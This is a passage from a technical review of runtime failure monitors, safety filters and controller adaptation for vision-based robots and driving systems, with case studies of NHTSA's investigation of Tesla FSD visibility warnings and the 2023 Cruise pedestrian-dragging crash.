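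Balanced accuracy alone can favour monitors that warn too late. Failed runs in this benchmark continue to the time limit, while successful ones end when the robot completes the task. A timer that went off just before the limit would therefore detect every failure with few false alarms, but its warnings would come too late to be useful.

Setting the alarm threshold separately at each time step allows a small chance of a false alarm at every step, and these chances add up over hundreds of steps. Calibrating the threshold on the largest deviation in each run avoids this, much as Dixit and colleagues scored each room by its worst view. For ReAP's detector on OpenVLA, calibrating on whole runs raised balanced accuracy from 0.618 to 0.744 but delayed the warnings.

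The base rate of failure affects what share of warnings are right, for whole runs as well as for single steps. With one random seed and one threshold setting, ReAP warned in 62 of OpenVLA's 75 failed runs and in 21 of its 75 successful ones, so 75% of its warnings were right. If the policy failed in only one run out of 20 and the monitor's miss and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 13% of its warnings would be right. A monitor can therefore become less useful as the policy improves, unless its false-alarm rate also falls.

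### Unfamiliar views and dangerous ones

Novelty scores rest on the assumption that a robot is more likely to fail when its view differs from those in successful runs. This is reasonable if the robot has drifted from its usual path. But an unfamiliar view can be harmless, as new lighting mostly was in Srivastava and colleagues' simulated houses. A robot can also fail when its view looks familiar. If a gripper closes 5 mm too far to one side of a handle, the image may look almost exactly like one from a successful run until the handle slips out.

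Tests on new tasks show the first problem clearly, because even successful runs look unfamiliar. Park and colleagues tested a novelty score that measures distance from typical features while allowing for their normal variation. With OpenVLA, its balanced accuracy fell from 0.670 on familiar tasks to 0.513 on new ones, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. LogpZO fell from 0.658 to 0.545. However, on another benchmark, VLABench, a score based on the nearest stored examples reached 0.704 on new tasks, almost as high as the 0.713 of Park and colleagues' own method.

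The structure of the features may explain why novelty predicts failure so unreliably. Liu and colleagues plotted DINOv2 features from OpenVLA's runs along the two directions in which they vary most. The points grouped mainly by task, and failed and successful runs of the same task lay close together. OpenVLA's internal features showed a similar pattern. A distance computed from all the features would mostly reflect differences in appearance between tasks.

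The DINOv2 features still contained information about failure. A detector trained on their plain average outperformed every competing method on the researchers' combined measure of accuracy and timing. Training on failures evidently helps a monitor find the relevant directions among many larger but irrelevant ones.

One result that seems to show that unfamiliar inputs can be harmless needs more checking. Mahato and Ren report no failures in 100 runs with altered colours, but 43 of 100 runs from the same starting states failed with the original colours. They do not explain the difference. Altering the colours is unlikely to have prevented every failure, so there may have been an error in the experiment or its records.

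### Shared blind spots

A monitor that reads only the encoder's features, like a policy that does the same, cannot use information the encoder has discarded. If the encoder has discarded the difference between a scene that leads to success and one that leads to failure, the monitor must give both the same score. Reading a deeper layer of the policy does not help, because later layers cannot recover the lost information.

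A monitor with its own encoder could avoid the policy's blind spots, but only if the two encoders lose different information. ReAP does not use the policy's internal features, but it starts from DINOv2, which is also one of OpenVLA's two encoders. Replacing DINOv2 with CLIP in ReAP's detector lowered its combined score only slightly, from 0.671 to 0.654. This suggests that the choice of encoder mattered little on average for these tasks, but it doesn't show whether the two versions missed the same failures and so shared blind spots.

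ReAP's results suggest that its detector and action-based predictor tend to miss the same failures. In the 75 failed OpenVLA runs, the detector missed 30 failures, the predictor missed 17, and both missed 13. If the misses had been independent, both would have missed about 7. The two parts share an encoder and an output layer, so a common blind spot could explain the overlap. Some failures may also be hard to see in any camera image. Engineers could distinguish these explanations by adding a third monitor with an unrelated encoder and checking whether it catches the 13.

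Applying a monitor to a different kind of shift also tests what it has learned. Mahato and Ren fitted a probe to images covered by a black rectangle, then applied it unchanged to images that jittered from side to side. In the failed runs, AUROC fell from 0.972 to 0.689 and AUPRC from 0.352 to 0.062. The probe therefore responds to more than the rectangle, but it lost most of its ability to find pre-failure steps. The remaining signal could be a real sign of failure, a general sensitivity to damaged images, or a correlation with elapsed time. The jittered runs used the same tasks and starting states, so this test was easier than a new environment would be.

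How well a monitor transfers between tasks varies with the method and the experiment. ReAP's balanced accuracy was 0.770 when Liu and colleagues trained it on all ten tasks, but 0.677 when they trained it on seven and tested it on the other three. A simple novelty score reached 0.661 in the same test, and the difference between it and ReAP was well within the variation between seeds. The score of Park and colleagues' monitor fell much less with OpenVLA, from 0.852 to 0.834, but on VLABench it fell from 0.856 to 0.713.

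Moving a monitor to a different policy tests it against policy-induced shift, because the new policy takes the robot through different states. ReAP reached 0.818 on π0 after training on OpenVLA's runs, compared with 0.865 after training on π0's own. On OpenVLA, it reached 0.676 after training on π0's runs, compared with 0.770 after training on OpenVLA's own. A monitor may therefore need recalibration, and perhaps retraining, after a policy update.

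### Detecting and recovering from failures on a real robot

Most of these experiments record warnings without acting on them, or test only crude responses such as pausing. *RoboMonitor* (Ajith, Narayanan and colleagues, 2026) connects a monitor to a system that tries to recover. The monitor uses camera images and the written instruction, but none of the policy's features. It identifies the current phase of the task, estimates the probability of failure, and detects when the robot has finished.

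To reduce the need for labels, the researchers first trained the monitor's visual encoder on 25 hours of ordinary robot recordings by having it help predict future image features from the robot's commands. They then fine-tuned the monitor on a small number of runs with detailed labels. In the real-robot test, one arm picked up a reel and handed it to a second arm, which placed it in a box. When the monitor detected a failure, the system ran a recovery behaviour that engineers had prepared.

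| | Real robot, packing reels | Simulation, sorting tools |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 40 | 40 |
| Failures during the trials | 18 | 12 |
| Failures detected | 15 | 11 |
| Failures recovered | 13 | 11 |
| Recoveries triggered by a false alarm | 0 | 0 |
| Trials completed | 35 | 39 |

On the real robot, the system detected 15 of 18 failures and recovered from 13. If the failures occurred in different trials and each would otherwise have ended its trial, the monitor raised the number of completed trials from 22 to 35 out of 40. The benefit is probably real, but the rates are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for the detection rate is about 59% to 96%, and although there were no false triggers in the 40 trials, that result is compatible with a false-trigger rate of up to about 7% of trials.

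How well the monitor detected failures also depended heavily on its training data. In a separate test on recorded runs, its average precision for failures, a close equivalent of AUPRC, was 0.46 after training on 52 labelled runs and 0.72 after training on 100. A monitor built on a model designed to judge task progress scored 0.59 after training on 52 runs.

RoboMonitor can detect a failure after it becomes visible, such as a missed grasp or a dropped object, whereas Mahato and Ren's probe has to detect the steps that lead up to one. RoboMonitor's task is easier, which may help explain why it caused no false recoveries. Detecting a failure after it happens is acceptable when the robot can pick the reel up again. If the first visible sign of failure is a broken part or a collision, the monitor has to warn earlier, when the evidence is weaker and false alarms are harder to avoid.

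## Overriding or adapting a robot once its features are unreliable

A warning prevents a failure only if the robot then acts differently. RoboMonitor, for example, ran recovery behaviours that engineers had prepared for one task. More general responses are to replace dangerous actions using a safety filter, switch to a more cautious policy, or adapt the controller to the new conditions. All of them need information about the robot's surroundings, which often comes from the same camera and encoder that prompted the warning.

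### Training a safety filter on encoder features

Engineers start by training a failure classifier, h(z), on labelled images. Its output is negative when the features z show a failure, such as a collision, and positive otherwise. But a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car that is 5 m from a wall and needs 8 m to stop has not hit anything yet. The engineers therefore also train a value function,

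V(z) = min{h(z), max over a of V(z′)},

where z′ stands for the features that follow action a. V is the lowest value of h that the robot will encounter if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If h measured the distance to the wall in metres, with negative values beyond it, the car would have h = 5 but V = −3.

At each step, the filter estimates the value that would follow the policy's proposed action. If the estimate is above a small margin, the robot carries out that action. Otherwise, it carries out the action with the highest estimated value. The estimates can come from a world model that predicts z′, or from a "critic", a network that rates each action directly from the current features. Unlike the barrier functions described earlier, this approach needs neither a position estimate with a known error bound nor known equations of motion.

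### Recorded crashes

Yang and Sibai (2024), in *Pre-Trained Vision Models as Perception Backbones for Safety Filters in Autonomous Driving*, built safety filters on four frozen encoders using DeepAccident, a set of simulated crashes recorded by six cameras on the car. They used three training methods. Two of them, iDBF and SABLAS, learn a barrier function and a model of how the features change, while the third directly learns a boundary between safe and unsafe actions. The table shows the results for VC-1, averaged over five seeds.

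| Training method | Safe actions accepted | Unsafe actions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| iDBF | 92% | 45% |
| SABLAS | 87% | 54% |
| Direct boundary | 27% | 92% |

The first two filters miss about half of the unsafe actions, and the third blocks most of the safe ones. Yang and Sibai note that filters on camera features were competitive with filters that received the true positions and velocities. But even with the true values, iDBF and SABLAS rejected only 50% and 53% of unsafe actions, so perception was probably not the main problem.

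The data are a more likely cause. Each recorded state comes with only one action, so the network never trains on both a safe and an unsafe action in the same state. With the two barrier methods, the filter's decision depended almost entirely on the state rather than on the proposed action. The study also tested the filters only on recordings, so it doesn't show where a car would go after an override.

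### Five encoders in closed loop

*Designing Latent Safety Filters using Pre-Trained Vision Models* (Tabbara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared five pre-trained encoders, counting DINOv2's global and dense features separately, in filters that controlled simulated robots. A humanoid had to put an apple in a bowl without touching the bowl, a car viewed from above had to avoid two obstacles, and a car with an onboard camera had to cross an arena containing hazards. The next table shows the number of failure states per run, averaged over 50 runs, for filters that used a critic.

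| Filter's encoder | Humanoid | Car viewed from above | Car in arena | Arena runs that reached the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 4.98 | 8.18 | 61.06 | 100% |
| Trained from scratch | 2.82 | 5.96 | 36.04 | 28% |
| DINOv2 (global), frozen | 1.28 | 4.96 | 48.62 | 44% |
| DINOv2 (global), fine-tuned | 0.42 | 0.60 | 30.68 | 26% |
| R3M, frozen | 1.88 | 8.44 | 73.42 | 86% |
| R3M, fine-tuned | 0.44 | 7.90 | 48.52 | 32% |
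| VC-1, frozen | 4.76 | 8.92 | 53.48 | 38% |
| VC-1, fine-tuned | 1.74 | 7.26 | 19.40 | 24% |

Fine-tuning reduced violations in 14 of the 15 pairings of five encoders with three tasks. Six of the 15 frozen versions led to more violations than having no filter, compared with one of the fine-tuned versions. An override based on poor features can therefore make a robot less safe.

Fine-tuning also made the filters more cautious. In the arena, the fine-tuned versions reached the goal in only 20 to 32% of runs, and the humanoid never completed its task with fine-tuned VC-1. Because fine-tuning changes the features the world model has learned to predict, engineers must either retrain the world model or rely on the critic.

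A good failure classifier did not guarantee a good filter. In the arena, a classifier on frozen dense DINOv2 features had a correlation of 0.923 with the simulator's ground truth, against 0.785 for VC-1. But the VC-1 filter had slightly fewer violations than the DINOv2 filter (53.5 against 57.7), and the gap widened after fine-tuning (19.4 against 35.8). The classifier must only recognise a failure in the current image, but the value function must also capture how the robot's motion could lead to one.

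### Safe and unsafe situations with the same features

Like the policies and monitors described earlier, a filter cannot distinguish a safe situation from an unsafe one if both produce the same features. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) measure how cautious a filter must be as a result. They group recorded transitions with similar features and actions into cells, and define "overlap" as the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 200 of 1,000 safe transitions share a cell with an unsafe one, the overlap is 20%, and a filter that makes one decision per cell must reject those 200 in order to reject every unsafe transition.

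Engineers can set the filter's threshold by using conformal prediction on a calibration set of unsafe actions, so that the filter accepts a new unsafe action with a probability of at most, for example, 5%. This bound holds for any encoder, but a poor encoder usually makes the filter reject more safe actions.

Mootz and colleagues compared three designs in a visual navigation task. One used the planner's frozen features, another added safety labels to the world model's training, and the third used a separate encoder trained only on safety labels. The separate encoder had the lowest overlap, rejected the fewest safe actions and let the robot reach the most goals. It can recover information that the planner's encoder discards, but not information missing from the image.

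The 5% bound holds only if the unsafe actions that arise during use resemble those in the calibration set. As with the enlarged boxes of Dixit and colleagues, this is hard to ensure because the filter's decisions change where the robot goes. Rejecting an action also helps only if the backup policy keeps the robot in states from which it can recover.

### Why an unfamiliar state can look safe

A value function trained on a world model's predictions also learns that model's mistakes. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that must avoid a circle and a rectangle. The training data never show the car entering the rectangle. When the world model predicts such a move, the car jumps to a safe position elsewhere. The value function can therefore rate driving into the rectangle as safe.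 Checking the predicted features for novelty would not reveal the mistake, because they look like ordinary training features.

The UNISafe method measures uncertainty about the transition from the current features to the next. Several networks each predict a normal distribution for the next features, based on the current features and the action. The uncertainty u is the entropy of their combined prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If all the networks predict the same distribution, u is zero, even if that distribution is wide because the outcome is noisy. For two networks that predict a single number with standard deviation σ, u is 0.38 when their means are 2σ apart, and it approaches 0.69 as the means move further apart.

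UNISafe counts a transition as a failure if u exceeds a threshold ε. It replaces h(z) with

min{h(z), κ(ε − u)},

where κ is a positive constant, and trains the value function on the result. The filter can then steer the robot away before it reaches a region where the predictions are unreliable. Seo and colleagues report that this worked in simulation and on a real arm, including when a person controlled the arm in a game of Jenga.

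Choosing ε using held-out runs from the same source as the training data guarantees that the filter recognises most familiar transitions as familiar, but not that it detects unfamiliar ones. The networks may all make the same wrong prediction, especially if the encoder gives a new obstacle the features of a familiar scene.

*When World Models Lie* (2026) describes a filter that compares the model's predicted features with those the encoder produces during the run, and becomes more conservative as the prediction error grows. The comparison can reveal a mistake that all the networks in an ensemble share, but only after the robot has taken a step that the model predicted badly.

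### Switching to a more cautious policy

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* describes a robot that switches between a fast policy and a cautious one. A predictor forecasts a risk that the robot can soon check, such as how close the nearest car will be three steps later. The robot uses the cautious policy whenever the forecast risk plus a margin q reaches a threshold. After measuring the true outcome, it updates the margin:

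q(t+1) = q(t) + η(m(t) − α).

m(t) is 1 if the forecast was wrong by more than the margin and 0 otherwise, α is the target miss rate, and η is the step size. This rule keeps the long-run miss rate near its target under any shift, as CoSMO's rule for adjusting its label sets does. If both α and η are 0.1 and the errors lie between 0 and 1, the miss rate over any 1,000 steps is at most 1.1 percentage points above the target.

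The researchers trained the policies and the predictor in a highway simulation with speeds of 20 to 30 m/s, then raised the speed limit. Each run ended when the car crashed or after 40 seconds.

| Speed limit | Fast policy alone | Switching between policies |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 33.6 s at 29.0 m/s | 38.7 s at 24.2 m/s |
| 40 m/s | 19.4 s at 35.1 m/s | 37.8 s at 23.9 m/s |
| 50 m/s | 13.3 s at 36.0 m/s | 34.9 s at 25.3 m/s |

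With switching, the average speed stayed within the training range even when the limit was much higher. The method therefore seems to have worked largely by keeping the car in familiar conditions. The policies in this simulation received the positions and speeds of nearby cars instead of images, so the test did not involve an encoder.

Another policy received the forecast and margin as inputs and was trained with reinforcement learning to use them. With a limit of 50 m/s, it lasted only 20.1 seconds. The researchers suggest that the policy never learned how to act when the margin was large because the margin was always small during training.

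They also tested switching on a Unitree Go1 quadruped that estimated its position with a tracking camera. The predictor forecast whether the tracking system would report an error, and the robot slowed down or sped up accordingly. On closed paths, the robot generally ended closer to its starting point than a version that ignored the margin, though it usually took slightly longer. They ran each path only three times per condition.

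The guarantee limits how often the forecasts miss, but not how often the robot crashes. When applied to the whole policy, it also assumes that after enough misses the robot will reach conditions where its forecasts are more accurate. Slowing down can achieve this if fast motion causes the errors, but not if the lens is dirty. The robot also needs correct feedback, because the margin will not grow if the tracking system drifts without reporting an error.

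### Correcting an action instead of replacing the policy

*TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) keeps the original policy and adjusts its actions when they are likely to lead to failure. It gives each step of a run one score based on whether the target object is in view, whether the encoder's features resemble those from the demonstrations, and how well the gripper is placed for a grasp. A network, Q(s,a), estimates the lowest score over the rest of the run. If Q is negative, the system makes small adjustments to the action in the direction that raises Q fastest, until Q is no longer negative or it has made ten adjustments.

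To collect failures without damaging a robot, the researchers built a digital copy of the scene from 100 photographs. They ran the policy in this copy about 500 times per task, with displaced objects and added noise, and about 40% of the runs failed.

The real-arm experiments covered two tasks, with 50 trials per condition. The reported success rate rose from 25% to 100% on one task and from 20% to 100% on the other. The 25% can't be exact, because 25% of 50 trials is 12.5, but the improvement is far too large for this to matter. Fifty successes in a row are compatible with a true success rate of about 94%.

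Another learned safety function, compared with TAIL-Safe, detected unsafe states well (AUROC 0.987), but following its gradient produced a safe action in only 6.9% of cases. The function was almost flat among unsafe actions, so its gradient gave little indication of how to improve them. Disagreement among five copies of the policy barely detected failures (AUROC 0.525), because the copies often chose the same wrong action.

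TAIL-Safe's assurance is empirical and applies to narrow conditions. Objects must be within 5 cm and 30° of their positions in the digital copy, and the lighting must leave them visible. The experiments used rigid objects on a table, and the method currently requires a deterministic policy. Beyond these limits, Q becomes unreliable, and so does any correction based on it. Even within them, the digital copy can simulate contact too favorably. It predicted success for 8% of the grasps that failed in reality.

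### When detecting a change is easier than adapting

*Detecting is Easy, Adapting is Hard* (Zhao, 2026) studied a simulated walker that learned to walk from images. Its controller failed when its torso was three or five times heavier. A detector based on features from a frozen encoder distinguished normal from altered conditions with an AUC of at least 0.99. At a 5% false-alarm rate, it detected more than 95% of the altered cases, including those with torso weights not used to calibrate it. But detecting the change does not determine which joints the walker should move differently.

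Zhao left the original controller unchanged and, for each kind of change, trained a small network that adds a correction to the controller's actions. Each network learned from pairs of actions, one from a more successful run and one from a less successful run. "Preference accuracy" measures how well the network learned to favour the action from the more successful run.

| Change | Original return | Preference accuracy | Change in return with correction |
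|---|---|---|---|
| Torso 3 times heavier | 26.4 | 0.66 | +5.25 |
| Torso 5 times heavier | 26.8 | 0.66 | +5.95 |
| Gravity 5 times stronger | 21.3 | 0.78 | +2.61 |
| Actuator gear ratio at 30% | 65.2 | 0.78 | −17.05 |

The corrections with the highest preference accuracy were not the most helpful, and one of them may have done considerable harm. The last two effects narrowly missed statistical significance. With the altered gear ratio, the original return varied from about 15 to 90 between runs. Success may therefore have depended more on luck than on better actions, so the network learned to prefer actions with no real advantage.

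Even the significant improvements raised the return only from about 26 to 32, whereas the walker scored 935 in a separate test where only the friction changed. The main advantage of separate corrections was that they did not significantly affect walking under normal conditions. Fine-tuning the controller lowered the return under those conditions by 20 points in one set of runs and 50 in another, and applying one correction everywhere lowered it by 410.

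### Updating a controller while it runs

Adaptation worked much better in Lippi's experiment, where the controller could measure its error directly at every step. The network was a small controller with eight hidden neurons, not a vision encoder, and it worked alongside a conventional stabilising controller.

Lippi uses a sensitivity argument to derive the lasting shift that, as mentioned earlier, a fixed network causes in such a system. Let θ̃ be the difference between the network's weights and the best weights for the task, and let S(k) be the change in the state at step k per unit change in the weights. A weight change affects the next state directly through the action, by an amount Λ per unit. It also has a delayed effect through the current state, which the loop carries forward by a factor Φ. Together,

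S(k+1) = ΦS(k) + Λ.

If the stabilising controller keeps Φ between −1 and 1, S settles at Λ/(1 − Φ), and the state settles about Λθ̃/(1 − Φ) away from where it should be. For a single weight with Φ = 0.8, Λ = 0.5 and θ̃ = 0.1, this offset is 0.25. Such an offset can move the system into a region where the original values of Φ and Λ no longer apply.

Lippi tested this on a simulated oscillator,

x(k+1) = 1.05x(k) + 0.15x(k)³ + u(k) + w(k),

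where u is the control action and w is noise. The training data came from following a small wave with an amplitude of 0.3. At that distance the cubic term is only about 0.004, so the network could hardly learn it, but at x = 2 it is 1.2. When the system had to follow a much larger wave, the fixed network made it diverge in 64 of 100 runs. In the other 36, its mean squared tracking error was 0.122, compared with 0.204 for the stabilising controller alone and 0.0044 for a network that kept learning.

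The network must learn slowly enough not to destabilise the system. Near a minimum where the loss has curvature L, each update at learning rate γ multiplies the remaining weight error by 1 − γL, so the error shrinks only if γ is below 2/L. Lippi could not compute L during operation and limited the size of each gradient instead. The tracking error was 0.71 when the learning rate was too low, and 19.3 when the rate was high and gradients were not limited. A conventional adaptive controller without a neural network had an error of 0.0062, so most of the benefit came from adapting rather than from the network.

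These updates relied on accurate measurements of x, which a robot with an unreliable vision module may not have. In the one-number loop introduced at the start, a module that reads 0.1 too high makes the robot settle at −0.14. A learner that adjusted the action until the estimate was zero would move the robot to −0.1. It would then stop correcting, because the estimate would match the target even though the robot was still 0.1 away from it.

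### What the robot can still rely on

Suppose a smear on the lens hides an obstacle and a monitor correctly raises a warning. A safety filter still needs features that distinguish a blocked path from a clear one, both to reject the proposed action and to choose a better one. A separate safety encoder would not help if it used the same smeared image. A cautious policy would give the robot more time but would not restore its view, and adapting the controller would require a reward or position measurement that did not depend on the camera.

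Stopping needs much less information and is often safe for a slow indoor robot, but it can be dangerous for a car in fast traffic and impossible for a fixed-wing aircraft in flight. In those cases, the fallback needs another source of information, such as a radar or a second camera in a different position. Engineers can test whether a fallback is independent enough by adding the same fault to every image it uses, not only to the images the main policy receives.

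## Failures of perception and its warnings in cars on public roads

A car on a public road can meet glare, fog or an unexpected collision with no experimenter there to stop it. Two American cases are documented in detail in public records. The first is an open investigation into whether Tesla's driver-assistance system detects poor camera visibility and warns the driver in time. The second is a crash in San Francisco in which a driverless Cruise car hit a pedestrian, computed her position incorrectly, and then moved with her underneath it.

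### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but the driver must supervise it. It relies on cameras alone. When Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021, it added a "degradation detection system", a runtime monitor meant to recognise when poor visibility impairs FSD and alert the driver.

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened a preliminary evaluation of about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles in October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one of them, the Tesla killed a pedestrian.

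On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis. Its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) raises the totals to about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, still with one death, and lists six more incidents to examine. The 3.2 million are all the vehicles equipped with FSD in the model years concerned. NHTSA must complete an engineering analysis before it can seek a recall, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail. The upgrade does not mean that the agency has found the cars defective.

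In the crashes investigators had reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings where the alert was missing or late. NHTSA reports that in each of those, FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

The two failures probably share a cause, because glare that hides a vehicle from FSD also affects the images a camera-based monitor uses. Such a monitor can still work, since recognising a washed-out image is easier than finding a car in it. However, a radar could have reported an object the cameras missed.

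Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported to NHTSA a fatal crash that had happened in November 2023. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, which implies that it would have made no difference in the other six. "Affected" could mean anything from an earlier alert to no crash. In March 2026, NHTSA did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

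The list of crashes may also be incomplete. Tesla told investigators that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from consistently identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

### Tesla's position and the July 2026 request

Tesla's public statements about FSD in poor visibility are more confident than its instructions to drivers. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. But when someone posted that FSD struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied that it "can operate in all conditions". Tesla has also written that FSD can drive in whiteout conditions. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated July 2, NHTSA quotes these statements and asks Tesla whether each matches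 what the system can do.

Tesla has also claimed that a "direct photon-counting" capability eliminates the degradation caused by glare. It made the claim in an April 2025 earnings call, which NHTSA cites in its notice closing the preliminary evaluation, issued on the same day as the upgrade. If this means that the network works from the sensor's raw readings, it could recover detail that ordinary image processing discards, but not light that fog or dust has blocked. In the July letter, NHTSA asks for a technical description of the feature, test results and a list of the cars that have it.

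In the letter, NHTSA also asks about two versions of the monitor itself, called "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For each, it requests the size of the training data, the number of examples with fog, glare or dust, the alarm threshold, and the counts of correct and incorrect classifications. It also requests everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The letter does not describe the document's contents.

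Tesla had until August 12, 2026, to answer. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), published after a crash on October 13 that year, describes the engineering analysis as continuing and mentions no recall resulting from it.

### How early a warning has to come

A correct warning can still come too late to prevent a crash. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle that its cameras have missed. The driver takes 2.5 seconds to react to an alert and then brakes at 6 m/s². The car covers 30 × 2.5 = 75 m before the driver brakes and another 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m while slowing to a stop. To avoid a collision, the driver therefore needs the alert at least 150 m from the vehicle, which is 5 seconds away at 30 m/s.

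| Time from alert to impact if nobody brakes | Distance left when braking starts | Speed at impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | None | 30 m/s |
| 3 s | 15 m | 26.8 m/s |
| 4 s | 45 m | 19.0 m/s |
| 5 s | 75 m | 0 |

If the alert comes one second before impact, the car is 30 m away and crashes before the driver touches the brake. Even if the alert comes 4 seconds before impact, the car still hits the stationary vehicle at 68 km/h. If the vehicle ahead were moving at 20 m/s, the driver would only have to slow by 10 m/s, and an alert about 3.3 seconds before impact would be enough to avoid a collision.

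The reaction time of 2.5 seconds is realistic. A technical analysis that Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator cites studies in which attentive drivers took 1.1 to 1.6 seconds to respond to expected hazards, and about 2 to 3 seconds to respond to unexpected ones at night. Even with a reaction time of 1.1 seconds, the car in the illustration would need 108 m. Someone who has been watching a computer drive may take longer to respond than these drivers, particularly if the alert is easy to miss. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime, and NHTSA has asked for the reasons and for any tests of the effect on drivers.

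The agency also asks how much time passes between an obscuring condition coming into view, its detection, the alert, and FSD handing over control. Each delay leaves the driver less time to react. Suppose that glare begins 6 seconds before impact, the monitor needs 1.5 seconds of bad images to detect it, and the alert appears half a second later. The driver then has 4 seconds, as in the table's third row. Waiting for more bad images would prevent some false alarms, as with the robot-arm monitors described earlier, but the car would travel another 30 m during each extra second.

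In fog, the monitor has to respond to the fog itself, before any obstacle appears, by alerting the driver or slowing the car. If the cameras and the driver can see only 60 m ahead, an alert about a stationary vehicle will come too late at 30 m/s. With the same reaction time and braking, the car could stop within 60 m only if it were travelling below about 16 m/s. It also has to start slowing before it reaches thick fog, because otherwise it will enter too fast to stop within the distance the driver can see.

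### A misread collision in San Francisco

Fog and glare are environment shifts. The Cruise crash also began with an outside event, but the car's own movements affected its later sensor data.

On the evening of October 2, 2023, a Cruise car with nobody inside and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light. A pedestrian was crossing ahead of them against the signal. She passed in front of the Cruise car and stopped in the Nissan's lane because of oncoming traffic. The Nissan hit her and threw her into the Cruise car's path.

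Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and published a redacted version of Exponent's analysis in the filing mentioned above. The times below come from that analysis and from *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024), a reconstruction based on the same material.

| Seconds from the Cruise car's impact | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk | 2.5 m/s |
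| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 6.0 m/s |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her | 7.9 m/s |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane | 8.2 m/s |
| −0.25 | The car's computer commands braking and steering | 8.5 m/s |
| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 8.3 m/s |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 |
| 1.83 | The car starts moving again | Up to 3.4 m/s |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 m further on | 0 |

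The car had tracked the pedestrian correctly until the Nissan hit her. After that, it recognised her only intermittently, and it finally braked because it detected something in the space ahead.

The collision software used the object's tracked position just before contact to work out which side of the car had been hit. At that moment, the car's lidar sensors detected only the pedestrian's raised leg, bent out towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car instead of in front of it.

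A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop. The software's response to a side impact was milder, which was to stop in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but its map had the lane's edge in the wrong place, so it drove on toward an acceptable stopping place, dragging the pedestrian about 6 m.

A side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout. The software briefly detected the legs but did not identify or track them. Koopman (*Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, 2024) infers that the system had apparently not been trained on images of legs protruding from under the car, and argues that recognising them could have prevented the dragging. Exponent puts more weight on the error in position. After a collision, the software treated every object that was not a vehicle as a possible pedestrian, so failing to identify her did not affect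 its choice of response. The two explanations are compatible, because the wrong position led the car to start moving and recognising the legs would have been another chance to stop it.

Her body resisted the car's motion, and one wheel spun. The car stopped because a monitor comparing wheel speeds declared a fault 4 seconds after the car had begun to move again. The monitor did not identify the cause, but it did not rely on the cameras or lidar. Koopman notes that the manoeuvre might otherwise have continued for up to 30 m.

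Remote operators could not have prevented the dragging because the car was already moving when they connected, within about 5 seconds of the impact. If the software had kept the car stationary after its first stop, waiting for them would have blocked traffic for only a few seconds.

### How far the car created the situation

The Nissan would probably have thrown the pedestrian into the lane whatever policy the Cruise car followed, so that part of the event originated outside the Cruise car's control loop.

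The Cruise car's policy did affect how close the car was when she landed. The car more than doubled its speed while she crossed its lane, because its software predicted that she would be clear in time. It also didn't slow down when the Nissan hit her. Based on the published speeds, it was then about 23 m from where it later struck her. Braking at about 2 m/s², a third of the rate in the earlier illustration, would have stopped it before that point, even after a one-second delay.

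In a less critical assessment included in Cruise's filing, Exponent concludes that the car might not have avoided the collision even if it had reacted to the Nissan's impact. But Exponent also calculates that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided the collision completely, and the Nissan's impact came more than 2 seconds before that point. The conclusion fits a human driver, who might need 2 or 3 seconds to react, better than a computer. The computer's difficulty was recognising that a collision in the next lane was a reason to brake.

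The view after the impact is the clearest candidate for policy-induced shift. The side camera recorded legs under the car only because the car had run over the pedestrian. Ordinary driving data contain few or no such views, much as the expert's laps in the DAgger racing game contained no recoveries. The blocked lidar view also depended on the car's movement, since the car's own body hid the pedestrian as it reached her.

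The side-impact rule and the map error also contributed to the car's decision to move again. A policy that kept the car still after any collision with a possible pedestrian would have prevented the dragging, however badly the car perceived her. Cruise made a change of this kind in November 2023, when it recalled the software in 950 vehicles, and said the updated car would have remained stationary, according to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System* (2025). The crash is therefore only partly a case of policy-induced shift. An outside event started it, the car's movement produced an unfamiliar view, and a bad rule turned the resulting error into further injury.

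Engineers also can't tell from a single crash how much the car's actions increased the module's error. To measure that, they would need the original software and a simulator in which they could vary the car's speed and braking.

### What incident records can and cannot show

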